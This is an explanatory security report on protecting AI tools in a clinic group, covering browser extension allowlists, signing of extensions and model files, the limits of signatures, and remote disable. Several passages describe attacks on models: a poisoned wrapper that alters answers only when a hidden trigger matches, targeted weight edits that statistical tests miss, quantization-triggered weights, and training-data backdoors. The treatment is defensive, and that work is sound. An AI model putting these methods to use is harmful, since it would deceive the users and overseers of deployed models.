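The larger gap is that these policies apply only to browsers the organization manages. A nurse who opens the patient record system on a personal laptop does so with whatever extensions are installed there. Edge's allowlist doesn't work on Android or iOS, or on a profile signed in with a personal Microsoft account. To close this gap, the clinic group would have to block unmanaged devices from the record system, which a browser allowlist can't do. The allowlist also doesn't cover the browser's built-in AI features.

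Blocking all extensions by default in a managed browser keeps out extensions that steal data and also makes the allowed ones harder to attack. To exploit a flaw like ClaudeBleed, an attacker first needs another extension in the same browser, and the summarizer is the only extension installed on the clinic group's laptops.

### What a reviewed item reads

An allowlist can't make a permitted model safe from prompt injection or adversarial photos. Reviewers test an extension or model on some inputs, but the list then permits it to run on any input. The clinic group's site rules stop the summarizer from reading web mail and public websites, but it can still read referral letters in the record system.

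An allowlist of extension IDs protects managed browsers well against unknown extensions. It protects against bad updates only if the organization also controls versions, and it offers almost no protection against misleading content.

### How many organizations use allowlists, and what they cost

Data on how widely companies use allowlists is poor. *The State of Enterprise Extensions*, published by PixieBrix, which sells tools for building extensions, reports an autumn 2023 survey of more than 200 senior IT staff at American companies with over 1,000 employees. Three quarters of respondents said their company required approval for extensions, and a third said it blocked them. However, nearly three quarters also said that employees managed their own extensions. Many respondents must have reported both approval requirements and employee management, so "approval" must often mean a written rule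 rather than a technical block.

LayerX's telemetry comes from actual browsers, but only those of its customers. In its 2025 report, 52% of users had more than ten extensions. In the 2026 report, the figure was about one in four at smaller companies and one in six at large ones. LayerX attributes the lower number at large companies to stricter policies, but it doesn't explain the drop between the two reports, which may come from a different mix of customers.

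Government figures are more reliable but cover a different kind of software. Australia's Essential Eight is a set of eight security measures, including application control, which limits the programs that can run. *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), reports that 22% of Australian government entities had reached the second maturity level in all eight measures in 2025. The figure was 15% a year earlier, and the level has been mandatory for many agencies since July 2022, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*. An entity can miss the level because of any one measure, so more than 22% may have adequate application control. Still, the full set of requirements is evidently hard to meet, even for agencies that must meet it.

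The clinic group spends 104 hours a year on one extension, so a hospital with 40 approved extensions could need one or two full-time reviewers. In Google's console, the number of listed apps multiplied by the number of user groups can't exceed 500, so a hospital with 25 groups could list only 20 apps for each.

Strict allowlists may also lead staff to use unapproved tools, though the vendors' figures don't show how often this happens. For example, a nurse who can't install a translation extension can paste a patient's letter into a chatbot's website, where no extension policy applies. LayerX describes the reverse problem, in which AI extensions serve as a "side door" past network controls that block chatbot sites. Organizations that restrict only extensions or only chatbot sites probably shift some of the use to the other.

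Chrome can block all extensions but let users request one, which the administrator can then approve, refuse or install for them. This helps only if the administrator answers quickly. If a clinic group takes a month to review a translation tool, a nurse who needs to read a letter will have found another way to translate it.

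## How extensions and model files are signed and checked

The manufacturer needs to sign the list of approved hashes proposed for the clinic group's scanners, because an unsigned hash is enough only if it reaches the device by a route the attacker doesn't control. If the clinic group tests a model and keeps the model's hash in its own records, it can later tell whether any copy is the file it tested. A hash posted beside the download doesn't provide that assurance. Model hubs, the websites where developers share models, sometimes show hashes supplied by the uploader, which users have no certain way to verify, as Gan and Ghodsi (2025) point out in *Sentry*.

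*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes a signature, at its most basic, as a claim that a named identity vouches for a model with a particular hash. The device still has to get the signer's public key from a source it can trust, but that one key can verify every file and version the signer releases, while bare hashes need a safe delivery each time. The device also has to know which signer to expect, because anyone can create a key pair and use it to put a valid signature on a harmful file.

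### From the developer's upload to the user's disk

Chrome derives an extension's ID from its public key by hashing the key with SHA-256, keeping the first 128 bits and writing them as 32 letters. Only someone with the matching private key can release an update under that ID.

For extensions in the Chrome Web Store, Google holds that private key. Google's *Verified uploads in the Chrome Web Store* (2025) explains that the store signs each new package automatically, so anyone with access to the developer's account can upload a package and get it signed. Attackers were able to hijack Cyberhaven's extension with only permission to publish it.

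Since May 2025, developers have been able to protect uploads with their own key. The developer creates a separate key pair, gives the store the public key and signs each upload with the private one. The store rejects any upload without a matching signature. It repackages the uploads it accepts and signs them with the existing key, so the extension keeps its ID. This would probably have stopped the Cyberhaven attackers, unless they had also found the developer's private key. It wouldn't help if attackers took over an automated publishing system that holds the key. The protection is optional, so the clinic group would have to ask its summarizer's publisher whether it has opted in.

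The browser checks an extension package when installing it. Chromium's *crx_verifier.cc* (2017), part of the open-source code behind Chrome, performs this check. The package is a compressed archive preceded by a header that contains the extension ID and one or more public keys, each with a signature.

1. The browser hashes each public key and looks for one that produces the stated ID.
2. If the package has to come from the store, the browser also looks for the store's own key, which it recognizes by a hash in its code.
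3. It checks every signature against the ID and the whole archive, and rejects the package if any signature fails.

The signature that matches the extension's ID ties the package to that extension, and the store's signature shows that the package came through the store. A stranger can't produce either signature for the summarizer.

After installation, an extension's files sit in a folder where other programs may be able to edit them, so the store also supplies a signed file list. According to Chromium's *verified_contents.cc* (2014), the list contains the extension's ID and version and a hash for each file. Because the ID is in the signed part, nobody can pass off one extension's list as another's. When Chrome uses a file, it compares hashes of small blocks of the file with the signed list, according to Chromium's source file *content hash*. If the list is missing from the disk, Chrome downloads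 it again. Chrome disables an extension as corrupt for reasons such as a file whose hash doesn't match or one that isn't on the list, according to another source file, *content verify job*.

Chromium's developers describe the check in *verified contents* (2014) as a way to detect corrupted files on the local disk. It can't reliably stop malicious software already running on the computer, because such software can alter the browser and turn the check off, as a Chromium developer pointed out in an old bug report. The check also raises false alarms. Kulkarni (2025) reported one in *Chrome Extension Corrupted error for few users*, and a member of the Chrome team suspected a bug in which the check interferes with an installation still in progress.

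Chrome verifies only the store's signature on this list, so an extension that the clinic group hosted on its own server, without a list from the store, wouldn't get the same protection. The list also covers only files in the package, so Chrome's checks don't apply to model weights that an AI browser extension downloads after installation. To protect those weights, a developer can put their hash in the package, where the store's signature covers it, and have the extension compare it with the hash of the download.

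### One signature for a whole model

A model usually consists of several files. Besides the weights, a language model needs a tokenizer, which turns text into numbers, and a configuration file, which describes how to assemble the model. OpenSSF Model Signing is a format for signing all of them together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. It works as follows:

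1. The publisher's signing tool computes a hash of every file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list in a standard form.
3. It signs the list with a private key.
4. It saves the list, the signature and the information needed to check them in one small file, which the publisher posts beside the model.
5. The user's tool checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected signer.
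6. It hashes the user's copy of the files and compares each result with the list. If one doesn't match, the tool rejects the model.

The signature is in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change and existing programs can still load them. This also lets the format work with any type of model file.

A signed list of separate file hashes lets users check only the files they use, as the Coalition for Secure AI notes. This is useful because hubs often offer the same model in several file formats. Signing each file separately would be simpler, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) warns that users could then mix signed files from different releases. With new weights and an old tokenizer, for example, every signature would be valid, but the model could process its input incorrectly. A single hash over the whole model would prevent this, but users would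 have to download and hash every file even if they needed only some of them.

### One changed byte

Suppose each file of a toy language model contains one character. The weights file contains a 2, the tokenizer contains the letter a, and the configuration contains a 1. After the publisher signs the list, someone changes the 2 to a 3. The table shows the first eight characters of the real SHA-256 hashes.

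| File | Hash in the signed file list | Hash of the file on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | d4735e3a | 4e074085 |
| Tokenizer | ca978112 | ca978112 |
| Configuration | 6b86b273 | 6b86b273 |

If an attacker alters a model's weights, the signature on the list of hashes is still valid because the list hasn't changed. But the hash of the weights no longer matches the one on the list, so the verification tool rejects the model. The two hashes look nothing alike, so comparing them doesn't show whether the attacker changed one byte or the whole file.

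The attacker could also put 4e074085 in the list, but then the signature check would fail. If the attacker signs the edited list with a new key, the signature is valid but comes from the wrong signer, which the tool can detect only if the user has specified the right one. Users therefore have to configure the signing project's own tool before it can verify anything. Its documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), says there are "no sensible defaults" for this step.

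The attacker's easiest option is to delete the signature. That works on any device that accepts unsigned models.

The check also fails if a file on the list has been deleted. Red Hat demonstrated this by signing a copy of IBM's Granite model and then removing its configuration file.

### Held keys, certificates and short-lived certificates

A publisher can create one key pair and sign with the same private key for years. This requires no outside service and suits devices that are rarely online. But anyone who copies the private key can sign anything in the publisher's name on their own computer, without leaving a trace. To make copying harder, the publisher can keep the key in a hardware device that signs files without releasing it. If someone steals the key anyway, the publisher has to give every customer's device a new public key, which takes time when the devices are scanners on home visits.

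Certificates make keys easier to replace. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or organization. A manufacturer can lock away a root key and use it only to issue certificates for the keys that its staff use every day. The scanners store the root's public key, so they accept a new signing key as soon as it has a certificate. They also need a way to check whether a stolen key's certificate has been revoked.

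Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids long-lived signing keys. The publisher logs in with an account at a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the certificate is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and the publisher publishes proof of the log entry alongside the model, so users can check the signature after the certificate expires.

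With this method there is no old key to steal, but anyone who takes over the account can sign as its owner. Anyone can add entries to the log but nobody can change or delete them, so a publisher can detect misuse by watching for signatures under its own name. If one appears when the publisher hasn't released a model, an intruder or a dishonest employee has probably used the account.

The log doesn't block the false signature, though, so users' devices will accept the model until the publisher notices and warns them. Sigstore advises publishers to monitor the log, but a small company that never checks it gets little benefit from it.

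Sigstore recommends its own method as the default for all model developers. That makes sense for public models, whose users often know the author only by an account name. For the clinic group's scanners, a manufacturer's certificate seems a better fit, because the manufacturer can install the root's public key at the factory without depending on another company's login system. Sigstore also supports offline checks, so the choice doesn't depend on whether the scanners are online.

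### Download, installation and loading

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model immediately after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) want signatures checked at every use, including when a developer builds another model from the signed one.

The check at download catches a file that the hub or someone on the network has altered. A new model for the clinic group's scanners might then spend a week on a server or memory stick before a technician installs it, so it's worth repeating the check at installation. A check each time the model loads can also detect changes made on the scanner after installation, which the earlier checks can't. Apple's models seemed to lack this load-time check once researchers had suspended the system's seal.

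If a program hashes a model file, closes it and then reopens it to load the model, an attacker can swap the file in between. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) discuss this gap in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. A safer program reads the file into memory once and hashes the copy that the inference engine will use.

### What checking costs, and how tree hashing helps

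Checking the signature takes very little time because it covers only a short list. The delay comes from hashing the weights. Gan and Ghodsi found that a workstation processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, depending on the hash function. Spoczynski and Melara give a time of several minutes for a 100-gigabyte model.

Models on phones are smaller. At Gan and Ghodsi's slowest rate, checking a 1.6-gigabyte file, about the size of Gemini Nano at four bits per weight, would take about five seconds, though a phone or scanner may well be slower than their workstation. That delay is acceptable for a scanner that loads its model once each morning, but not for an app that loads one whenever the user opens it.

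Ordinary hashing with SHA-256 is hard to speed up because each step needs the result of the one before, so most of a graphics chip's thousands of small processors would have nothing to do. Tree hashing, also called Merkle tree hashing, lets them work on different blocks of the file at the same time. The program hashes each block separately, then combines the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left for the publisher to sign. Eight blocks give eight hashes, then four, then two, then the root. Apple uses this method to seal its system volume.

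A hash tree lets many processors hash blocks at the same time, and a program can check one block without reading the rest of the file. Gan and Ghodsi use blocks of 8,192 bytes, so a file of 8 gigabytes (2³³ bytes) has 1,048,576 blocks, and the tree above them has 20 levels. To check one block, the program hashes it and combines the result with 20 stored hashes, one at each level, to compute the root. If a developer changes one block, computing the new root takes the same amount of work. Chrome uses trees with blocks of 4,096 bytes for extension files, so it can check parts of a file as it reads them.

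A hash tree doesn't reduce the work of checking a whole file, because the verifier still has to hash every block. The signer and the user also have to build the tree the same way, because its root differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash.

Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, builds the tree on the graphics chip, where large models usually run. In their best result, with GPT2-XL and the SHA-3 hash function, it was 269 times as fast as the processor, cutting the delay to under a tenth of a second. With SHA-256, which model signing commonly uses, the same graphics card was only 1.1 to 30 times as fast, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. A data-centre chip was about 52 times as fast.

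The model's layout in memory also affects how much memory hashing takes. Copying all the weights into one continuous area before hashing them doubled the memory GPT2-XL needed, while hashing them in place added only 54 megabytes. The researchers tested Sentry on NVIDIA workstation and data-centre chips, and it doesn't yet support other makers' chips. The results show that frequent checks are practical on servers, but they provide little evidence about whether such checks are practical on a handheld scanner.

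### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, signed models carry a badge, and users can download the signature and check it themselves. NVIDIA's copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 also carries the badge, but the signature covers the copy, not Meta's work. Users get the certificate for the check from NVIDIA's server. An attacker who controlled that server could supply a false certificate along with a false model, so it would be prudent to save the certificate once and reuse it.

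IBM signs models in its Granite family with Sigstore but still calls the feature experimental. Users check that the signature comes from a particular IBM account, whose identity IBM's login service confirms.

Google tried to make signing automatic on Kaggle, its model hub. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the hub signs each model during upload under the uploader's account and shows other users that the signature is valid. Developers don't have to do anything, which should help adoption. But a signature made at upload can't reveal earlier changes to the file. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends also signing at the end of training, because an insider could alter the model before publication.

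In April 2025, Maruseac and colleagues wrote that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face showed whether an uploaded model matched the one its developers had trained. Publishers can post a signature file beside a model on any hub, but it's unclear whether Hugging Face now checks such files itself.

It's also unclear whether any common program for running models on a personal computer refuses unsigned ones by default. The available evidence suggests that this isn't the norm. NVIDIA and IBM both tell users to run the check with a separate tool, and the October 2025 version of that tool was still labelled "alpha". That same month, Gan and Ghodsi wrote that existing machine learning systems lacked any check of authenticity. This overlooks NVIDIA's signatures, but publishing a signature on a website doesn't protect a program that doesn't check it. For servers, Sigstore has introduced an add-on that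 validates models in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

The Coalition for Secure AI's claim that model signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model is true only for users who check the signature and know whose it should be. To find out whether its scanners check signatures, the clinic group can ask the manufacturer to take a spare scanner and try loading one model with a changed byte and another with no signature, both of which the scanner should reject.

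## What a valid signature does not prove

Suppose the spare scanner passes this test and rejects both the altered model and the unsigned one. The clinic group might conclude that any model its scanners accept is safe to run, but that follows only if five other things are true:

1. Nobody but the manufacturer can sign with the manufacturer's key.
2. The signed file list covers everything that shapes the model's behaviour.
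3. The file that runs is the one the developer signed, not a copy that someone else converted.
4. The manufacturer hasn't withdrawn this version.
5. The model was sound when the manufacturer signed it.

Any of these can be false while the signature is valid.

### Stolen keys

A signature check shows that the signer had the private key, but not whether the signer owned the key or stole it. An intruder may also use a publisher's signing system without copying the key, much as the Cyberhaven attackers got Google's store to sign their update. Such an intruder can sign only while they have access, and the system's records may show what they signed. But a thief with a copy of the key leaves no such records and can go on signing until devices stop trusting the key.

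Cancelling the stolen key also makes devices reject every legitimate model signed with it. Timestamps can help with this if an independent service signs a record of when it received each signature. If the key was stolen in June, devices can then continue to accept signatures timestamped before June. But the publisher often won't know when the theft happened, so it may be safer to sign every current model again with a new key.

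### Ageing algorithms

An attacker who can calculate a private key can forge signatures without stealing it. In the toy signature earlier, anyone who could factor 33 could work out the key. Real algorithms rely on problems that nobody is known to be able to solve in a practical amount of time, but this can change. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) warns that a device's software may stay in use for 20 years, while its signature may become untrustworthy within 10.

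Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies didn't name the algorithms, so it's unknown whether those used to sign models are affected. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Apple, Google, Microsoft and others had backed a faster switch on 2 December in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

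Model signing has only begun to move to post-quantum signatures. Sigstore (2025) added the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA to its specification for experimentation, but planned to wait for a well-tested implementation before using it in its public service. In January 2026, according to Trail of Bits, most of Sigstore still used one fixed older algorithm, and Trail of Bits had written ML-DSA code to show that a change was possible. The new signatures take up kilobytes instead of tens of bytes, but this is negligible for a model of several gigabytes. The file hashes can probably stay as they are, since SHA-256 would remain strong enough against a quantum computer, according to *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026).

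A device that accepts either an old or a new signature is only as secure as the weaker algorithm, so it must eventually refuse the old one. The device's own settings must determine which algorithm it accepts. Trail of Bits recalls a flaw in some software for checking login tokens, which used whatever algorithm each token specified, even if that was "none".

The clinic group's scanners would need to switch signature algorithms before anyone breaks the old one, because an attacker who had broken it could forge the update meant to replace it. The manufacturer should also be able to change algorithms more than once, because newer ones can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an AI-discovered attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature algorithm that no production system used.

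### Files outside the signature

A language model's answers depend on more than its weights. Developers usually add a wrapper, which is code that turns the user's question into a prompt and formats the reply, and a settings file that the wrapper reads. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tests what an attacker can do when a signature covers the weights but not the wrapper or its settings file.

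In this scenario, the attacker takes a sound model, leaves its weights unchanged, and publishes it with an altered wrapper and settings file. The wrapper contains a hidden marker. After the model answers, the wrapper checks the marker and its own text against two hashes in the settings file, and changes the answer only if both match. Someone who inspects only the settings file sees two unexplained hashes, while the wrapper alone doesn't show which values they must match.

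The researchers tried this on 15 models with harmless changes, mainly a visible banner added to the answer. Without any defence, the change reached the user in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. It did so in 73% to 82% of cases when the signature covered the weights but not the wrapper or settings, and in 66% to 76% with a filter that looks for suspicious prompts and outputs.

It's odd that signing only the weights made any difference, because the weights were unchanged and the signature check didn't cover the wrapper. Arif and colleagues attribute results below 100% to how programs displayed, interpreted or filtered the answers, but don't explain why a signature check would affect this. They also list partial signing among the defences that don't block the attack, so the lower figure is poor evidence of protection.

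Accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the attack either. Accuracy in classifying film reviews as positive or negative was 91.3% with the clean wrapper and 90.8% with the altered one.

The attack as designed also needs a secret key on the computer where the wrapper runs. The researchers put the key there, but an attacker who only uploads files to a public site has no obvious way to get one onto a stranger's computer. A wrapper could work without the key, but it would be easier to detect. Because a wrapper is ordinary code, an attacker who can get one to run could also do worse things than change an answer. The study is therefore more useful for showing the weakness of incomplete signing than for predicting what attackers will do.

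Arif and colleagues state that signing the entire bundle, including the wrapper and settings, and checking the signature when the model runs prevents the attack. This is true as long as the user requires the original developer's signature.

By default, the standard signing tool covers everything in a model folder except files belonging to git, a system for tracking changes, according to Sigstore's code documentation. Signers can also exclude files that they believe don't affect the model's behaviour, but if they are wrong, an attacker can change that behaviour by altering those files without invalidating the signature. An app's wrapper often sits outside the model folder, so it needs its own signature. The same applies to the program on the clinic group's scanners that crops and brightens each image before it reaches the model.

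### Quantized copies

People who run language models on their own computers mostly use quantized copies, often made by someone other than the model's developer. The developer may have signed the full-precision weights, but that signature doesn't cover the quantized copy.

If the person who made a quantized copy of a model signed it, users would know who made it but not whether it came faithfully from the original. A dishonest person could alter some of the weights before signing the copy, and the signature would still be valid.

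A more reliable check is to quantize the original model again and see whether the hashes match. Programmers check ordinary software in a similar way by rebuilding it, and can exactly reproduce over 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) investigates whether this also works for GGUF, a common file format for running language models on personal computers.

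One study examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, excluding two that had no weights in that format. It checked each of the other 198 for the original weights, the version of the quantization program, any calibration data (measurements of which weights matter most), and the settings used to compile the program. None recorded all four, partly because the format has no field for the compiler settings. The repositories' descriptions didn't give these settings either, although 19 named the program's version. For 148 of the repositories, the original weights and any calibration data were available, so they lacked only a record of how someone had run the conversion.

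Compiler settings can change the stored weights because they affect rounding. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6. Rounding after the multiplication gives 1.7 − 1.6 = 0.1, while rounding only at the end gives 1.69 − 1.6 = 0.09. Many processors can do either, and the compiler determines which. In most of the popular formats, the quantization program tries several values of the scale *s* for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two values are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one it keeps, and so change the stored weights.

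Liu and Tsai compiled the same program for a Mac and a PC and quantized the same model on both. The quantized files differed in three of the four formats they tried. Turning off the compiler's fused multiply-add made all four match, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked.

They then tried to rebuild eight files, two from each of four repositories. All four repositories came from one publisher that discloses an unusual amount, including the original weights and the calibration data. Using only the published descriptions, they reproduced one of the eight files. They then added the compiler setting and a list of the precision the publisher had used for each part of the model, both of which the descriptions left out. With these, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on a PC, and five on a Mac. The comparison covered the weights but not the descriptive text at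 the start of each file, where the program records local folder names.

The eighth file came from an older version of the program, which adapts itself to the processor it is compiled on, and the researchers never found the right combination. The two other failures on the Mac were harmless because the differing bytes represented the same numbers.

The "none of 198" figure covers only what publishers record. Someone who guessed the settings could reproduce at least three of the 198 files, and probably more, since the researchers tried only a few. If a guess fails, however, the checker can't tell whether the publisher altered the file or used other settings.

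Publishers also need to share the exact calibration data. When the researchers recalculated it from the same text for one model, none of the 186 entries exactly matched the published ones. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (blocks of numbers).

Liu and Tsai also tested whether statistics could distinguish tampering from ordinary rounding differences. The tests detected large or widespread random changes. But if the checker doesn't know the publisher's settings, an attacker could make about two million small random changes to a model with 1.5 billion weights without exceeding the normal variation. Targeted changes were harder to detect. They slightly adjusted the numbers for one word so that the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of the statistical tests detected the change.

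Liu and Tsai therefore recommend that whoever quantizes a model sign a record of every input and setting, so that other people can rebuild the file and post the result in a public log. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose an altered file if the recorded settings always give the same output.

### Why spot checks miss small changes

Rebuilding an entire model takes time, so a checker might prefer to rebuild a random sample of its blocks. Suppose someone has altered 10 blocks out of 10,000. Each random check then has a 0.1% chance of hitting an altered block and a 99.9% chance of missing. If the checker may pick the same block twice, the chance that *k* checks all miss is

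0.999^*k*.

The checker has a 95% chance of finding the tampering when *k*, the number of checks, is about 3,000. Never picking the same block twice reduces this to about 2,600, still more than a quarter of the file. If only one block is altered, the checker has to examine 9,500 of the 10,000 blocks for the same chance.

The fewer blocks an attacker changes, the more blocks a spot check must rebuild to catch the change, until it is nearly a full rebuild. The hot-and-cold example suggests that an attacker may need to change very few blocks.

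### What exact rebuilding can't catch

Rebuilding the file exactly shows that someone followed the stated steps with the stated inputs, but not that the inputs were good. The rebuilt file will match perfectly even if the calibration data was chosen to cause harm or the original weights are harmful.

An attacker can prepare weights that behave well until someone quantizes them. Suppose a toy model gives a warning when two weights add up to more than 0.5, and both weights are 0.4. At full precision the total is 0.8, so the model gives the warning. If quantization rounds each weight to the nearest whole number, both become 0 and the warning disappears. Nobody tampered with the conversion, so everyone who repeats it gets the same faulty model.

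Researchers had already demonstrated this kind of attack on GGUF models. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a small model and didn't get a working attack, but they call the test preliminary, so it is weak evidence about larger models.

The manufacturer of the clinic group's scanners trains and quantizes its own model, so the clinic group doesn't have to trust a third party's conversion. The group should still ask whether the manufacturer's accuracy figures come from the quantized model or the full-precision one.

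### Old versions with valid signatures

Suppose version 3 of the scanners' model misses marks near the edge of an image, and the manufacturer replaces it with version 4. The signature on version 3 is still valid, because it depends only on the file and the key, and neither has changed. An attacker who kept a copy can put version 3 back on a scanner, and the scanner will accept it. Security engineers call this a rollback or replay attack. A technician can also reinstall version 3 by accident from an old memory stick.

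A version counter prevents this:

1. The manufacturer includes a version number in the data it signs.
2. The scanner stores the highest version number it has accepted, in a part of the hardware where the number can go up but never down.
3. Before installing or loading a model, the scanner refuses any version number lower than the stored one.

Once a scanner has accepted version 4 of a model, it refuses version 3. If an attacker relabels version 3 as version 5, the signature no longer matches, because it covers the version number. The signed data should also name the product, or an attacker could install a newer model that the same manufacturer made for a different scanner.

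The counter also stops the clinic group from going back to version 3 when it has a good reason to. If version 4 turns out to be worse, the manufacturer has to sign the old weights again as version 5. The counter works only if the signed model has a version number. NVIDIA lists the version among the optional details in the OpenSSF format it uses, so some signed models may not have one.

A scanner that has never received version 4 will also keep accepting version 3, because its counter is still at 3. The manufacturer could regularly sign a short statement with the current version and an expiry date, and the scanner would warn its user or refuse to work if its latest statement had expired. For scanners that spend days offline, a one-month expiry period would be more practical than a one-day period, but it would give an attacker up to a month to use a withdrawn version.

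### Backdoors that predate the signature

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose a company trains a model to recognize fruit, and someone adds a few hundred photos of apples with a small blue sticker to the training data, all labelled "banana". The model learns to recognize ordinary fruit, but also learns that a blue sticker means "banana". The company's test photos have no stickers, so the model does well on them, and the company signs it without knowing about the backdoor.

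The signature and hashes pass every later check because nobody has changed the file since the company signed it, but the model still calls an apple with a blue sticker a banana. To find the backdoor by comparing hashes, the company would need the hash of a clean version of the same model, which never existed. Retraining on clean data wouldn't produce one, because the new weights would differ from the old ones throughout even if the original had no backdoor.

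Someone can plant a backdoor without access to the signing key or the finished model. They might supply training data, work for the developer, or have published an earlier model that the developer adapted. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) counts poisoned training data among the risks of openly shared models, and proposes that publishers sign their models and prove certain facts about the data they used. Such proof could show that a publisher trained a model only on a particular dataset, but someone would still have to find the poisoned examples in that dataset.

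Descriptions of model signing sometimes overstate what a signature proves. Red Hat writes that signing confirms that the model "is exactly what was intended by its creators". The creators of the fruit model didn't intend the sticker rule, yet their signature covers it. Google (2025) is more careful and says only that users can verify that they have the model its developers created.

Testing can reveal some backdoors, but nobody can try every possible trigger. The clinic group can ask where the manufacturer got its training images, whether it started from someone else's model, and who could change the images or that model. It can also test the scanners on its own images, which may expose ordinary errors but will probably miss a deliberately rare trigger.

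### What signatures do establish

A valid signature from the expected signer shows that the listed files haven't changed since someone with that signer's key signed them. The clinic group therefore doesn't have to trust the website that hosts the model, the network that delivers it or the memory stick a technician carries between rooms. An attacker who controls any of these can block a new model but can't replace it with an altered one. To get a harmful model accepted, the attacker has to compromise the manufacturer's key, signing system or training process, or find an old version that the scanners still accept. This is usually much harder than compromising a download page.

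Signed hashes also let the clinic group apply test results from one scanner to the others. If a clinician tests the model on one scanner and the other 59 have the same signed files and surrounding software, the results should hold for all 60. Without the hashes, the group would only know that all the scanners show the same version number.

If the manufacturer later discovers a backdoor or a dangerous error, the group can use the hashes to find every scanner that has the faulty model. But the signature will still be valid, so the scanners will keep running the model until someone replaces or disables it.

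## The purposes, mechanisms and dangers of remote disable

Suppose the manufacturer of the clinic group's scanners discovers that the current model overlooks one type of lesion, while nurses have 20 of the 60 scanners out on home visits. Remote disable would let the manufacturer switch off the faulty model without collecting the scanners, provided the command reaches them.

People often confuse remote disable with other actions that leave installed copies in a different state.

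| Action | What it does | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Delisting | Takes an item out of a store | Every copy that people have already installed |
| Uninstalling | Removes the software from one machine | Copies on other machines |
| Updating | Replaces one version with another | The old version, until the device installs the new one |
| Revoking a key | Ends trust in signatures made with it | Software on devices that check signatures only at installation |
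| Wiping a device | Erases its data, including any patient records | Copies of the data elsewhere |
| Physical stop button | Halts one machine on the spot | Every other machine |

Remote disable usually leaves the files in place, so it is easy to reverse and investigators can still examine the software. An update can have the same effect if the new version removes the harmful feature. In January 2025, Apple suspended its AI summaries of news notifications after the BBC complained about a false headline in one of them. Apple made the change in iOS 18.3, so phones that had not installed the update kept producing the summaries.

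News reports don't always make clear whether a company disabled installed extensions or only removed them from its store. ITPro's *Google purges 500 harmful Chrome extensions from its Web Store* reports that Google "deactivated" at least 500 extensions in 2020, after researchers linked them to a network of malicious advertising. But the article describes only their removal from the store, and doesn't specify whether they stopped working for the more than 1.7 million users who had installed them.

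### Reasons for stopping software or a model

Speed matters most when an extension is compromised. If the clinic group disables its summarizer over a false alarm, staff have to read whole records for an afternoon, which is a minor inconvenience compared with a possible theft of patient data.

Withdrawing a faulty model is harder because clinicians may depend on it. The manufacturer has to decide what the scanner should do without the model, and whether an older version is safer than none.

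When someone steals a scanner, the main concern is the patient images stored on it. Disabling the model wouldn't protect them, so the group needs to erase the images or destroy the key that decrypts them.

A seller may also use remote disable to enforce a licence, for example when a customer stops paying. This protects the seller's income but sometimes harms the people who rely on the device.

Remote disable is a poor way to stop an unsafe physical action. If a model is moving a robot arm towards someone, a command from another city may arrive too late, so the machine needs a stop button that works without a network.

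A single switch for all these purposes would be dangerous because it could let an accounts department stop a medical scanner over an unpaid invoice. Only people responsible for patient safety should be able to do that.

### Browser blocklists

Chrome learns about harmful extensions in two ways. According to a description in Chromium's code, the browser checks extensions at installation and at startup against a list from Google's Safe Browsing service. If it finds a match, it sends the extension's ID to Google and gets a verdict. Chrome's update service can also mark an extension as malware or a policy violation. The browser contacts this service every five hours, according to WonderProxy.

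The Chromium code (2014) lists four kinds of verdict: malware, security vulnerability, violation of store policy, and potentially unwanted software. It also has an "unknown" value for when the browser can't reach the server.

Chrome disables malware without offering the user a simple way to turn it back on. Extensions that violate policy or are potentially unwanted software go on a "greylist". Chrome disables these too, but still shows them to the user, who can switch them on again (Chromium, 2021). In Chromium's tests, an extension stays disabled as long as either of two sources lists it, and Chrome switches it back on once neither does (Chromium, 2021). But if the user has switched an extension back on after a policy verdict from one source, a policy verdict from the other doesn't disable it again.

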